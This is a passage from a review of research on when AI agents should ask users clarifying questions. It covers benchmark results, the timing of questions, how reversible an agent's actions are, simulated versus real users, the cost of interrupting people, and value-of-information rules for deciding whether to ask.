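Tao and colleagues tried a gentler method, a prompt that warned the agent about possible ambiguity and told it to ask when necessary. Average accuracy across ten models rose from 28.6% to 33.7%, and the F1 score for detecting ambiguity, which combines precision and recall, rose from 45% to 65%. With the warning, Claude Opus 4.7 completed more individual steps, but its final accuracy fell from 39.8% to 38.9%. One unresolved step can still make the answer to a long question wrong. In *iPrefBench*, a separate round of questions before the task raised ask recall, but it also led to more unnecessary questions.

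The number of questions an agent asks is a poor guide to its performance, even when it has the user's history. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave phone agents a log of the user's activity and a simulated user to question. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 44% of the 86 personalised tasks and asked 0.4 questions per task. Seed 2.0 Pro asked about twice as many and completed about 30%. The researchers infer that the main difficulty is turning the user's answers into correct actions, rather than deciding whether to ask.

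However, they attribute 66.7% of Sonnet 4.6's failed personalised tasks to insufficient clarification, 27.1% to satisfying only some of the user's preferences, and just 4.2% to trouble operating the phone. Both findings can be true, because Seed 2.0 Pro may make poor use of the answers it gets while Sonnet 4.6 asks too few questions. The average number of questions doesn't show which problem an agent has.

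In some of the failures counted in the 66.7%, the agent might have found the answer by reading the log more carefully. The simulated user in *KnowU-Bench* knows the user's full profile, and the benchmark doesn't separate preferences the agent could find in the log from details only the user can supply.

### Can more searching replace a question?

An unsure agent can keep searching instead of asking the user. Tao and colleagues measured how well this works on 146 ambiguous steps that nine models had all reached. They sorted the runs by how many searches the agent made and whether it asked a question.

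| What the agent did | Average success at the step |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked | 93.4% |
| Guessed after no more than three searches | 56.5% |
| Guessed after more than three searches | 51.9% |

With every model, agents that searched and then asked did far better than those that guessed. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched and then asked at 55% of the steps, and the other models at between 23% and 48%. Agents almost never asked before searching, which seems sensible, since a search can reveal the options the user needs to choose between.

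Tao and colleagues also argue that prolonged searching before a guess is worse than guessing early. They suggest that by then the agent has usually seen several candidates and is uncertain, but does not ask. The evidence against prolonged searching is weaker, because the difference is less than five percentage points and MiniMax-M2.7 did slightly better after more searching. Agents probably also search longest at the hardest steps, so the extra searches may reflect difficulty rather than cause failure.

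The benefit of asking is harder to attribute to other causes, because the user's clue directly identifies the right answer. The 93.4% figure may still make the agents look somewhat better than they are, because they chose when to ask and may have asked where the ambiguity was easiest to see.

Qwen3.6-Max is an extreme example of this selectiveness. It asked only 0.07 questions per task, but 95% of them addressed the real ambiguity and 89% led to progress. MiniMax-M2.7 asked nearly nine times as often, and 61% of its questions led to progress. Qwen3.6-Max had the lowest accuracy of all eleven models, at 12.3%, because it asked too few questions for their quality to help much.

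Searching is still necessary. Without a search tool, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro's accuracy fell from 43.1% to 2.4%. Searching and asking the user supply different information. A search can find both restaurants called the Anchor, but it can't show which one the user means.

### How far do the *iPrefBench* results apply to web agents?

All 130 tasks in *iPrefBench* concern one invented user, Jordan Avery, so the results could partly reflect this user's particular habits and apps. *KnowU-Bench* has four fictional users and shows that the choice of user can matter. Seed 2.0 Pro's average score was 71.3% for a researcher but 48.5% for a grandmother, while Sonnet 4.6 stayed between 72% and 79% for all four. Testing with only one of these users would have given a misleading picture of the gap between the two models.

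However, the general finding does not seem to depend on Jordan Avery. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 fictional users with more than 2,000 preferences in total, and tasks such as ordering deliveries and booking travel. In some tasks, the right choice depends on a fact that is in neither the request nor the history, so the agent has to ask the user or investigate. Claude models averaged 46.0% on ordinary personalised tasks and 27.4% on tasks with a missing fact. DeepSeek models fell from 44.1% to 27.8%, and GLM models from 36.4% to 19.3%. Agents could find some of the missing facts without the user, so failing to ask does not fully explain the lower scores.

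*iPrefBench* has only 130 tasks, so its ranking of the models is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 5's success rate runs from about 39% to 56%, which just includes Sonnet 5's rate of 39.2%.

The 26 phone apps are simpler than the open web because they are simulations that the researchers can reset before each task. A live website may change its layout, block automated visitors or run out of tables halfway through a booking, so web agents would probably complete fewer actions than the phone agents did. It is unclear whether they would ask more questions. The web might present more visible obstacles that prompt them to ask, but it also has many forms with default values, which could let them continue without asking.

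The agents in the main test also received the user's entire log. Ning and colleagues provided it so that a failed search could not be mistaken for a failure to understand the user. This also excluded some specialised phone-control models, which either couldn't take in such a long log or began to produce invalid commands when they did.

A web agent with years of browsing records would normally have to search them rather than read them all, as in *Persona2Web*, which makes it harder to decide whether to ask. An agent that has read the whole log can tell whether it mentions tomorrow's party size, but one that searches and finds nothing can't tell whether the detail is missing from the history or the search missed it, as happened with the Baltimore Orioles. It could search again, ask a question that may be unnecessary, or guess. *iPrefBench* does not measure how well agents choose between these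 options when they are unsure what the history contains.

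## How much does the moment of asking matter?

An agent that keeps searching before it asks the user may build on a wrong assumption. In *Persona2Web*, agents did about equally well whether they looked up the user's preferences at the start or during the task. But the agents chose when to do the later look-ups, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when information arrives too late.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, tested how much timing matters by giving agents a missing detail at different points in a task. They used 84 tasks and more than 6,000 runs.

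### Separating timing from the skill of asking

The tasks come from the earlier project that deleted details from instructions for office work, tool use and code repair. Each agent started with the incomplete instruction and could not ask for the missing detail. Partway through, the user supplied it in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

The message arrived after the agent had taken 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the number of actions that the same model needed with full instructions. In a 20-action task, that meant after action 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18. For comparison, agents also attempted each task with the full instruction from the start, and with the detail missing throughout. They had three attempts under each condition, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

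This design separates the effect of timing from the agent's skill at noticing missing information. When agents decide when to ask, those that ask late may do badly because the answer came too late, or because agents that are slow to notice missing information are also worse at the task. Here, the researchers gave every agent the same correct answer at a point they chose.

The results show the value of receiving an answer, which is probably higher than the value of being able to ask for one. A message that supplies a missing detail also draws attention to it. In the code tasks with a missing input, agents succeeded 100% of the time when the message arrived at the 10% mark, but only 83% of the time when the original instruction included the same information. The groups are small, so some of this difference may be due to chance.

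### The commitment model

Gulati and colleagues expected a late answer to lose value as the agent did more work that depended on the missing detail. They call the share of such work commitment, $C(t)$, and write:

$$V(t) \le V(0) \times \bigl(1 - C(t)\bigr)$$

Here, $V(0)$ is how much the answer improves the chance of success if the agent has it from the start, and $V(t)$ is the improvement if the answer arrives at time $t$.

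Suppose an agent needs ten actions to book a table, and knowing the restaurant from the start would raise its chance of success from 40% to 80%, so $V(0)$ is 0.40. After five actions, the agent has chosen a restaurant and started a booking there, and four of these actions depended on the choice of restaurant. $C(t)$ is 4/10, so learning the right restaurant now can add at most 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.24 to the chance of success. If party size had the same initial value but had affected only one action so far, the limit would be 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36.

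This example measures commitment against the whole task, whereas Gulati and colleagues define it as a share of the actions taken so far. Under their definition, an agent whose first action depended on the goal would be fully committed at once, and the user's answer would already be useless.

The researchers expected goals and background context to lose value quickly because these affect almost everything the agent does. They expected inputs, such as a file's location, to lose value more gradually because these affect only some steps. The formula is hard to test because it sets only an upper limit and the researchers did not measure commitment separately for each kind of detail.

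### What happened when the answer came later?

The table shows success rates for tool-use tasks from the MCP-Atlas benchmark and code-repair tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Each group consists of task-model pairs.

| Tasks and missing detail | Pairs | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | 18 | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
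| Tool use, input | 28 | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Tool use, constraint | 23 | 12% | 17% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| Tool use, context | 5 | 60% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Code, goal | 21 | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Code, input | 24 | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Code, constraint | 31 | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |
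| Code, context | 12 | 75% | 92% | 92% | 67% | 92% | 92% | 67% |

The effect of timing is clearest for goals in the tool-use tasks. Agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through succeeded almost as often as those with the full instruction. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means after the first action or two. At 30%, most of the gain had disappeared, and by 70% all of it had.

In one case, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. Without further detail, all three models whose runs the researchers describe chose JSON, a format meant mainly for programs. When the models learned at 10% that the user wanted CSV, they produced it from the start. At 50%, two of the three had to discard three to five actions, and by 90% all three had finished the work in JSON.

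Gulati and colleagues conclude that inputs keep their value until about halfway through a task. In the tool-use tasks, inputs lost fewer percentage points than goals, but they also started with fewer. The gain from learning an input fell from 13 points at 10% of the way through to 3 points at 30%, by which time both inputs and goals had lost about three-quarters of their early value. In the code tasks, inputs lost value faster than goals. This evidence supports asking early more strongly than it supports setting a separate deadline for each kind of detail.

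The office tasks, from a simulated workplace called TheAgentCompany, add little evidence about timing. Even when given full instructions, agents solved only 20% of the missing-goal tasks and 29% of the missing-input tasks. They solved none of the missing-constraint tasks under any condition.

The groups are also small. The fall from 78% to 50% for tool-use goals is a drop from 14 to 9 successes out of 18, and several of the 18 pairs share a task. The group sizes for the code tasks add up to 88, although 18 tasks and three models can make only 54 pairs. The office groups add up to 130, although only 90 pairs are possible. Gulati and colleagues say they counted each pair under only one kind of detail, so either this description or the table must be wrong.

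They also argue that the timing effects depend on the tasks rather than the models, because the models' results were strongly correlated. But the correlation was highest in the office tasks, where timing had little visible effect, so it may mainly reflect that the same tasks were difficult for all the models.

### Is a late answer worse than none?

In Gulati and colleagues' code tasks, agents that received a missing goal, input or constraint 70% or 90% of the way through did better than agents that never received it. Receiving the goal at 90% still raised success from 46% to 71%. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which says that delaying any kind of clarification past the midpoint "degrades performance below never asking at all".

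Of the 22 results for answers at 70% or 90% across all three benchmarks, twelve are higher than the result without the answer, four are the same and six are lower, only two of them by more than four percentage points. For inputs in tool-use tasks at 90%, success was 25% instead of 33%, a difference of two or three successes. For context in tool-use tasks at 70%, agents succeeded in two of five cases instead of three.

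Some code results may make late answers look better than they are, because a few of the tasks take only one action when the instructions are complete. In those tasks, the message arrives after the first action in all five conditions, including the one labelled 90%.

A late answer can still do harm in some cases. In one office task, agents learned halfway through a budget report that all figures should be in thousands. Some tried to rescale it and introduced rounding errors, which lowered their scores below those of agents that were never told. But Gulati and colleagues ran statistical tests only for benefit, not for harm. They found a significant benefit for goals and constraints when the missing detail was critical to success and arrived by 30%. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that there is no sharp cutoff after which an answer becomes useless, which fits their results better than the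 abstract does.

### How much work does a late answer waste?

Even when a late answer allows the agent to succeed, the agent may have to redo work. Gulati and colleagues counted the actions that the agent took before the message but did not take in a run with full instructions. When the message came at 90% instead of 10%, the share of such actions rose from 0% to 22% in the office tasks and from 38% to 53% in the tool-use tasks. In the code tasks, the number of such actions rose from 0.7 to 10.4.

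The percentages understate the increase, because a later message also follows more actions. In a ten-action tool-use task, an early message comes after one action and a late message after nine, so the increase is from about 0.4 actions (38% of one) to about 4.8 (53% of nine).

However, not all of these actions are wasted. In one task, an agent that didn't know which table held the customer records explored the database until it found it. An agent with full instructions would have skipped this exploration, but it was still useful. Two runs with identical instructions can also differ, so some of the counted actions may be unrelated to the missing detail.

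### When do models choose to ask?

In a separate experiment, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide when to ask a simulated user questions. Each model completed 100 sessions across seven office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Sonnet 4.5 halfway through.

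The researchers call these sessions "unscripted", but they warned the models in the prompt that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it. Gemini 3 Flash therefore did not follow a direct instruction, and the other two models might have asked even less without that instruction.

The researchers also say GPT-5.2 asks too much, but it asked in about half of the sessions, which is not obviously excessive. Every task was missing a detail, though agents could solve some tasks without it.

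The tool-use tasks suggest that the models asked their first questions too late to gain much from learning a goal, but these sessions used office tasks, where learning the goal earlier or later had made no measurable difference. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, even though Sonnet 4.5 asked later and less often. Better timing alone would probably not have made either model succeed.

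### Can the agent undo what it has done?

The commitment model treats work that depended on a wrong assumption as lost, but on a website an agent can often correct that work. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) argue that how much harm late information does depends on whether the agent can reverse its actions. They sort actions into four kinds, shown here with examples from the web.

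| Kind of action | Example | Cost if the agent then learns it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Reading a restaurant's page | No correction, only lost time |
| Reversible | Selecting a party size on a form | A small correction |
| Compensable | Booking a ticket with a cancellation fee | The fee |
| Irreversible | Making a payment that has settled | The agent can no longer fully meet the request |

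The share of the task completed is a poor measure of how late a question comes. An agent can still change the party size after filling in a whole booking form, as long as it hasn't submitted the form, but it can't recover a non-refundable deposit even if it paid it in its second action.

A late correction doesn't always require starting again either. Zhai and colleagues tested a system that goes back to just before the first conflicting action it can't simply reverse, then continues from there. On simulated tools, it did about as well as restarting the whole task but discarded only about one-fifteenth as many completed steps.

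Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence from web tasks in *When Users Change Their Mind*. They withheld part of the request in 165 tasks on copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a map service, and supplied the missing part 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the way through the task.

| Model | Never supplied | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% | 47% | 56% | 55% | 57% |
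| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 47% | 44% | 41% | 42% |

Late information was far better than none, and Opus 4.5 did at least as well with late information as with early. Zou and colleagues suggest that stronger models can reuse work they have already done. They also report that weaker models did worse when the information came later, but several rows for different models in their table are identical to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

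Agents still have to correct everything that depended on the old assumption. In one task, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the journey should start at Randyland. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the "From" field and reported times for the wrong route. Likewise, if an agent booking a restaurant table learns that the party is five instead of two, it must change the number and check the free times again, because a slot for two may not have room for five.

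### Asking at the start or when the need appears

The office, tool-use and code tasks don't correspond neatly to personal web tasks. "My usual restaurant" could count as a goal, because it determines what the agent books, or as an input, because the agent can find it in a record. A party size seems most like a constraint, and only the code tasks provide useful evidence about constraints. Any deadline for asking about a user's preferences is therefore inferred from quite different tasks.

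*iPrefBench* provides more direct evidence for asking at the start. Ning and colleagues added a stage where, before the task, the agent had to identify what it couldn't learn from the history and ask the user about it. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 39% to 54%, and its ask recall from 26% to 85%. Qwen3.8-27B's success rate rose from 26% to 35%.

Judging from its scores, Sonnet 5 obtained about 96 details that it could get only by asking, up from 29, but its unnecessary or repeated requests rose from about 19 to 130, or one per task. The extra stage also told the agents to look for gaps, which they often failed to do on their own, so timing alone does not explain the improvement.

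*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect in software development. Agents had to build programs from incomplete requests based on real freelance jobs. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 49 of 100 tasks when it had to finish its questions before coding, but 26 when it could alternate between questions and coding. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 39 and 13, respectively. Agents that asked during coding also understood the requirements less well at the end, perhaps because they confused old assumptions with new answers. However, as in *iPrefBench*, a separate stage for questions may have helped by making the agents consider the requirements at all.

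Some choices become visible only on the page. For *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded the everyday web tasks that four blind and low-vision people gave to an agent. In 182 tasks, the agent reported success even though the user's preference was unclear. In 107 of these, the request left something open, such as the date of a flight or what "best chocolate" meant. In the other 75, several options fitted the request. For example, one user wanted the cheapest sweetened sparkling water, and several flavours had the same lowest price. An agent could ask about the flight date immediately, but it could offer the choice of flavours only after sorting the products.

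In a test based on these tasks, the agent took an average of 5.4 steps and needed the user's input at step 3.8 on average. Peng and colleagues compared three versions of an agent built on GPT-4o. Among tasks that needed a question, the version that looked for ambiguities only at the start handled 32%, and the version that looked at every step handled 41%. The third version, which also completed essential actions such as sorting before it asked, handled 66%.

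This comparison favours later questions by design, because an agent got credit only if it paused at the step the researchers had marked. An agent that asked for a flight date before that step would fail the test, even though the user could have answered.

A question at the start has another advantage if the user is slow to reply. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that can continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Suppose it has three steps of such work, and the user has a one-in-four chance of replying during each step. The average wait for a reply is then four steps. If the agent works first and asks afterwards, it takes 3 + 4 = 7 steps on average. If it asks first and works while it waits, it takes:

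$$3 + 0.75^3 \times 4 \approx 4.7 \text{ steps}$$

The second term is the chance that the user still hasn't replied after three steps, multiplied by the average further wait.

For the restaurant booking, the agent should therefore ask for the time and party size together at the start, since the request omits both, and find the restaurant in the history while it waits. If the restaurant turns out to require a non-refundable deposit, the agent can ask about that on the payment page before paying.

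## How do real people respond to an agent's questions?

Most tests of whether agents ask questions use a language model to play the user. The model is given the answers in advance, replies immediately and has no other task for a question to interrupt. Real people may reply vaguely, object to being interrupted or not reply at all.

### How a simulated user works

Ning and colleagues use Claude Sonnet 5 to play their fictional user, Jordan Avery. For each task, the model receives a profile with 92 entries about Avery, the request, and any details the agent can learn only by asking, such as the party size. They instruct the model to answer only what the agent asks, since a volunteered detail would hide the agent's failure to ask for it. If the model doesn't know the answer, it should say so, and if a question is too vague, it should ask what the agent means.

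Other simulated users follow similar rules. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the simulated user replies "That is irrelevant" when its background information doesn't contain the answer. *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (2026) tests agents on calendar requests such as a meeting "on Jack's usual slot". Its simulated user has the date but gives it only if the agent asks. Gulati and colleagues were more lenient than *iPrefBench*, where an agent has to ask for the right thing. When they let agents choose when to ask, any question returned all the deleted text.

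Researchers simulate users mainly because real people are expensive. Testing seven models on 130 tasks takes 910 runs, and a person would have to be available throughout each one.

Ning and colleagues checked 89 of the simulated user's replies and found that 86 (97%) stuck to the profile and the hidden details and answered exactly what the agent had asked. Two of the three failures came from tasks with no ask-only details, where the agent asked an unnecessary question and the simulated user made up an answer. The simulated user may therefore be least reliable with agents that ask unnecessary questions.

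This check shows that the model follows its script, but not that a person would answer the same way. When an agent asked how much to send a friend for a ticket, the simulated user replied "$85". A real person might not remember the price, or might tell the agent to send half of whatever it was.

### How people answered in Ask2Decide

Tang and colleagues compared a simulated user with real people on Ask2Decide, their planning benchmark in which an operator knows facts missing from the agent's records. Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions, covering 22 of the 43 tasks. The agent ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

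The participants were not experts in rostering nurses or routing vehicles, so the researchers gave them notes containing the hidden facts, an automatic check of each plan, and optional hints about which note a question concerned. Participants answered the agent's questions in their own words and accepted or rejected up to three plans per session.

The researchers then ran the same agent with a language model as the operator. The model had the same notes and rules but no data on how people reply. People wrote shorter replies, averaging 24 characters versus 35 for the model (without spaces and punctuation). The largest difference was in replies to wrong plans from the agent. In 43% of these, people rejected the plan or hinted at the problem without giving the fact that would correct it, compared with 7% for the model.

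In the restaurant example, this is the difference between "No, that's wrong" and "No, there are five of us". After the first reply, the agent still has to find out what was wrong.

The 43% figure might not apply to everyday use. The rules limited participants to answering questions about specific objects, and some may have thought volunteering a correction would break the rules. But an automatic check also flagged wrong plans for participants, whereas someone glancing at a booking confirmation might miss the mistake.

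The missing corrections had little visible effect on the final plans, which were unworkable in 7.6% of sessions with people (about six of 79) and 6.1% of runs with the simulated operator (about four of 66). The agent's first plans were unworkable more often with the simulated operator (48.5%) than with people (32.9%).

Tang and colleagues used the human sessions to build a more realistic simulated operator, CalOp. For each reply, a program picks a type of behaviour, such as rejecting a plan without explanation. It picks each type about as often as people showed it. A language model then selects the relevant facts and writes the reply, using real replies as examples. CalOp left out the correcting fact 48% of the time. Across 11 measures of how it replied, CalOp differed from people about half as much, on average, as the original simulator did.

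CalOp was not clearly better than the original simulator at predicting results. The agent's final plan was the best possible one in 82% of tasks with people, 83% with the original simulator and 77% with CalOp. CalOp came closer to the results with people on how often the final plan was workable, but all these differences are small.

*JumpStarter* (2024), a planning assistant, also used records from 16 sessions with real users to make its simulated users less compliant. The real users had saved only 75% of the drafts the assistant generated.

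### Do agents ask for the facts that matter?

Tang and colleagues tested four models on all 43 tasks, with CalOp as the operator. The table shows how many of the facts that change the best plan each model learned before its first plan, and how many decoys (similar facts that don't change the best plan) it learned.

| Model | Questions per task | Facts that matter | Decoys | First plan unworkable | Final plan unworkable |
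|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% | 44% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% | 58% |

The three models that asked regularly learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the decoys, so they chose their questions only slightly better than if they had ignored the plan. This advantage disappeared on 17 of the larger planning problems, which involve many flights, ships or clients. On those problems, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the decoys.

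Planning ability was a smaller problem. When the models received every fact at the start, only 5–28% of their first plans were unworkable.

Rejections helped even GLM-5.3 Flash, which hardly asked anything. Its share of unworkable plans fell from 98% to 58% after it had a chance to revise them. Tang and colleagues therefore judge how well an agent asks by its first plan. This also makes sense for web agents, since by the time a user rejects a booking, the agent may already have paid for it.

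### Are simulated users too easy?

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play the customers in the 165 tasks of τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves customers of a shop or an airline, and compared them with 31 language models playing the same roles.

The models tended to give all their information early and rarely showed real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried another approach, whereas people would push back. Zhou and colleagues conclude that this creates an "easy mode" in which agents succeed more often than they do with people. On a 100-point scale of similarity to human users, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models did not reliably behave more like people.

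However, simulated users don't make every task easier. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-4o agent on 18 of the shop tasks with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. With American participants, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, but only 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five. Some of the improvement on the hardest tasks may be due to chance, because the researchers had selected tasks that the agent failed every time.

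The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (51% of the time) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39%). Results with the simulated user predicted results with the second group less accurately than results with the first.

In both studies, people acted out a customer's instructions rather than pursuing their own goals. They could find the answer to a question in the instructions, whereas someone planning a real dinner might not have decided yet.

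### What does an interruption cost?

People often delegate a task so that they can do something else, and a question from the agent then interrupts them. *If Not Now, When?* (Adamczyk and Bailey, 2004) studied how much the moment of interruption matters. Sixteen people edited documents, summarised videos and searched the web while a full-screen window occasionally asked them to choose a headline for a news story.

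The researchers expected the best moments to be between steps, such as just after correcting a spelling mistake, and the worst to be during one. Participants rated their annoyance 56% higher at the worst moments than at the best, and their frustration 49% higher. They also rated the program 43% more respectful of their work when it interrupted at the best moments. Timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took.

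A web agent can see the page it is working on but usually not what the user is doing elsewhere, so it can't easily pick a good moment to interrupt with a question. An advantage of asking right after the request is that the user hasn't yet turned to other work.

In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people play a personnel manager answering three batches of 12 emails. During two of the batches, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them about every two minutes.

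People took between 20 and 21 minutes to finish an interrupted batch, not counting the time spent on the interruptions, and 23 minutes to finish an uninterrupted one. They didn't make more errors when interrupted, but their emails were slightly shorter. Their average stress rating rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale, and their frustration from 4.7 to about 6.5. Mark and colleagues suggest that people work faster to make up for the time they expect to lose.

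Questions about personnel matters were no less disruptive than questions about unrelated topics, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party. An agent's question might therefore be disruptive even if it is relevant. But few agents would interrupt someone every two minutes, so these results probably exaggerate how disruptive one or two questions would be.

It is also unclear whether interruptions increase people's stress or the time they take to finish a task. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), a working paper, found longer task times but no effect on stress, the reverse of Mark and colleagues' results.

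### Do people want the agent to ask?

Peng and colleagues give more direct evidence. They interviewed the four blind and low-vision people whose web agent tasks they had recorded. In 95% of the ambiguous cases discussed, the person had never realised there were several options. One said that without the interview, "I wouldn't know there were several choices at the same price." A lack of complaints therefore doesn't show that users are happy with an agent's guesses.

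The researchers' own agent, Morae, pauses when it finds such a choice. It plays a sound and presents a short form with the options or missing details, including any defaults the website has filled in. Ten other blind or low-vision people tried Morae, OpenAI's web agent Operator, and TaxyAI, the open-source agent on which Morae is based. Their nine tasks included adding the highest-rated beer to a shopping basket and creating a calendar event.

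| Average result | Morae | Operator | TaxyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 129 seconds | 87 seconds | 56 seconds |
| Tasks completed | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Choices that matched the user's preferences | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Usefulness, out of 7 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 3.2 |

All ten participants preferred Morae, even though it took the longest. The pauses don't fully explain this preference, because Morae also gave audio feedback on each action and worked better with screen readers. Operator showed its progress through screenshots, which blind users couldn't check for themselves. The participants also focused on the agent throughout a paid session, so a pause didn't interrupt other work.

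Users seem to have accepted Morae even though it tended to pause unnecessarily. In a separate technical test, about 40% of its pauses came too early or in tasks that didn't need one. It completed 45% of the tasks that needed no pause, compared with 56% for Operator.

Participants didn't agree on how often an agent should pause. One was comfortable letting it continue alone but thought other blind users might want more pauses, and suggested a setting for this. Another wanted Morae to show how confident it was in its suggestions, to help them decide when to step in. A fixed limit on questions would suit some of these users better than others.

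Simulated users' ratings are a poor substitute for asking people how they felt about an agent's questions. In Zhou and colleagues' study, models rated conversations more favourably than people did, and GPT-5.1's overall ratings were higher than people's by 18% of the scale.

### How far can we trust scores from simulated users?

A score is more trustworthy when it depends less on the simulated user's answers. In the main *iPrefBench* test, agents asked so rarely that most runs never involved the simulated user, so the finding that agents ask too little would probably hold with real people.

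The benefit of a separate stage for questions is less certain. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded more often with this stage, but it sent an average of 1.37 messages per task to a simulated user that answered promptly and almost always accurately. The gain would be smaller if real users skipped some questions or replied to only part of a message.

Small differences between agents also call for caution, because scores can depend on which model plays the user. When Seshadri and colleagues kept the same agent on all 115 shop tasks and changed only the model playing the customer, the agent's success rate ranged from 67% to 76%. That 9-point spread is about as large as Claude Opus 5's 8.5-point lead over Sonnet 5 in *iPrefBench*. The choice of simulator probably matters less in *iPrefBench*, because its agents talk to the user much less.

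These scores also don't measure what an agent does when nobody answers. Researchers could test this by making the simulated user ignore some questions. An agent that asked for the party size and got no reply might wait, leave the booking unfinished, or guess and pay a deposit for a table for two.

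## When is a question worth its cost?

Answering a question takes the user's time and attention, so an agent should ask only if the answer is likely to improve the result enough to justify the interruption. Decision theorists call this expected improvement the value of information. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a rule that a language model can apply while it works.

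### The rule

Let $\theta$ stand for one thing the user might want, such as an aisle seat, and $b(\theta)$ for the probability the agent gives it. $U(\theta, a)$ is the utility of an action $a$, meaning how much it is worth to the user, if $\theta$ is what they want. An agent that acts now should choose the action with the highest expected utility:

$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta, a)$$

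If the agent asks a question $q$ and receives an answer $y$, its probabilities change from $b$ to $b_y$, and it can choose the best action again. It doesn't know the answer in advance, so it averages over the possible answers, weighting each by its probability $p(y \mid q)$. The value of the question is this average minus the value of acting now:

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

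If each question costs $c$, the agent should ask the question with the highest value of information (VoI) when that VoI is greater than $c$, and otherwise act. It repeats the calculation after each answer.

### One question in four situations

Suppose an agent booking a flight thinks there is a 70% chance that the user wants an aisle seat and a 30% chance that they want a window seat. The right seat is worth 10 to the user and the wrong one 4. Booking the aisle seat without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. If the agent asks, it can book the right seat, so the question is worth up to 10 − 8.2 = 1.8.

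| Situation | Value of acting now | Value after asking | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is 70% sure | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 | 10 | 1.8 |
| The user's history raises its confidence to 95% | 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 = 9.7 | 10 | 0.3 |
| It is 70% sure, but a wrong choice costs 40 because the ticket can't be changed | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5 | 10 | 15 |
| It is 70% sure, and the user can correct a mistake at a cost of 0.5 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9.5 = 9.85 | 10 | 0.15 |

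In each case, the value of the question is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm the mistake would do. For the ordinary ticket, that is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8.

The value of 15 applies only if the agent has to book one seat or the other. If it could leave the booking unfinished, with a value of 0, it would do that rather than accept an expected loss of 5, and the question would be worth 10. All four values also depend on the user replying. If a fifth of questions got no useful reply, the question about the ordinary ticket would be worth 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44.

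### Why not ask whenever confidence is low?

How sure an agent should be before it acts without asking depends on what a mistake would cost, so the simpler rule of asking below a fixed confidence threshold, such as 90%, doesn't suit every task. If a question costs 0.5, the agent should ask about the ordinary ticket when it is less than about 92% sure, and about the unchangeable ticket when it is less than 99% sure. If the user can correct the seat for 0.5, the agent should never ask, because a question always costs 0.5 and a guess costs that only when it is wrong.

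Dong and colleagues illustrate this with two guessing games in which each question lowers the score by 0.05. Naming the right animal adds 1, and diagnosing the right illness adds 10. In the animal game, an agent using the value of information stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca, with only 55% confidence. An agent with a 90% confidence threshold asked 17 questions to reach the same answer. In the medical game, the threshold agent stopped after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. The other agent calculated that another question was still worth 0.70, continued to the thirteenth, and changed the diagnosis to constipation. The researchers chose these games as illustrations, so the results don't show how often the methods differ.

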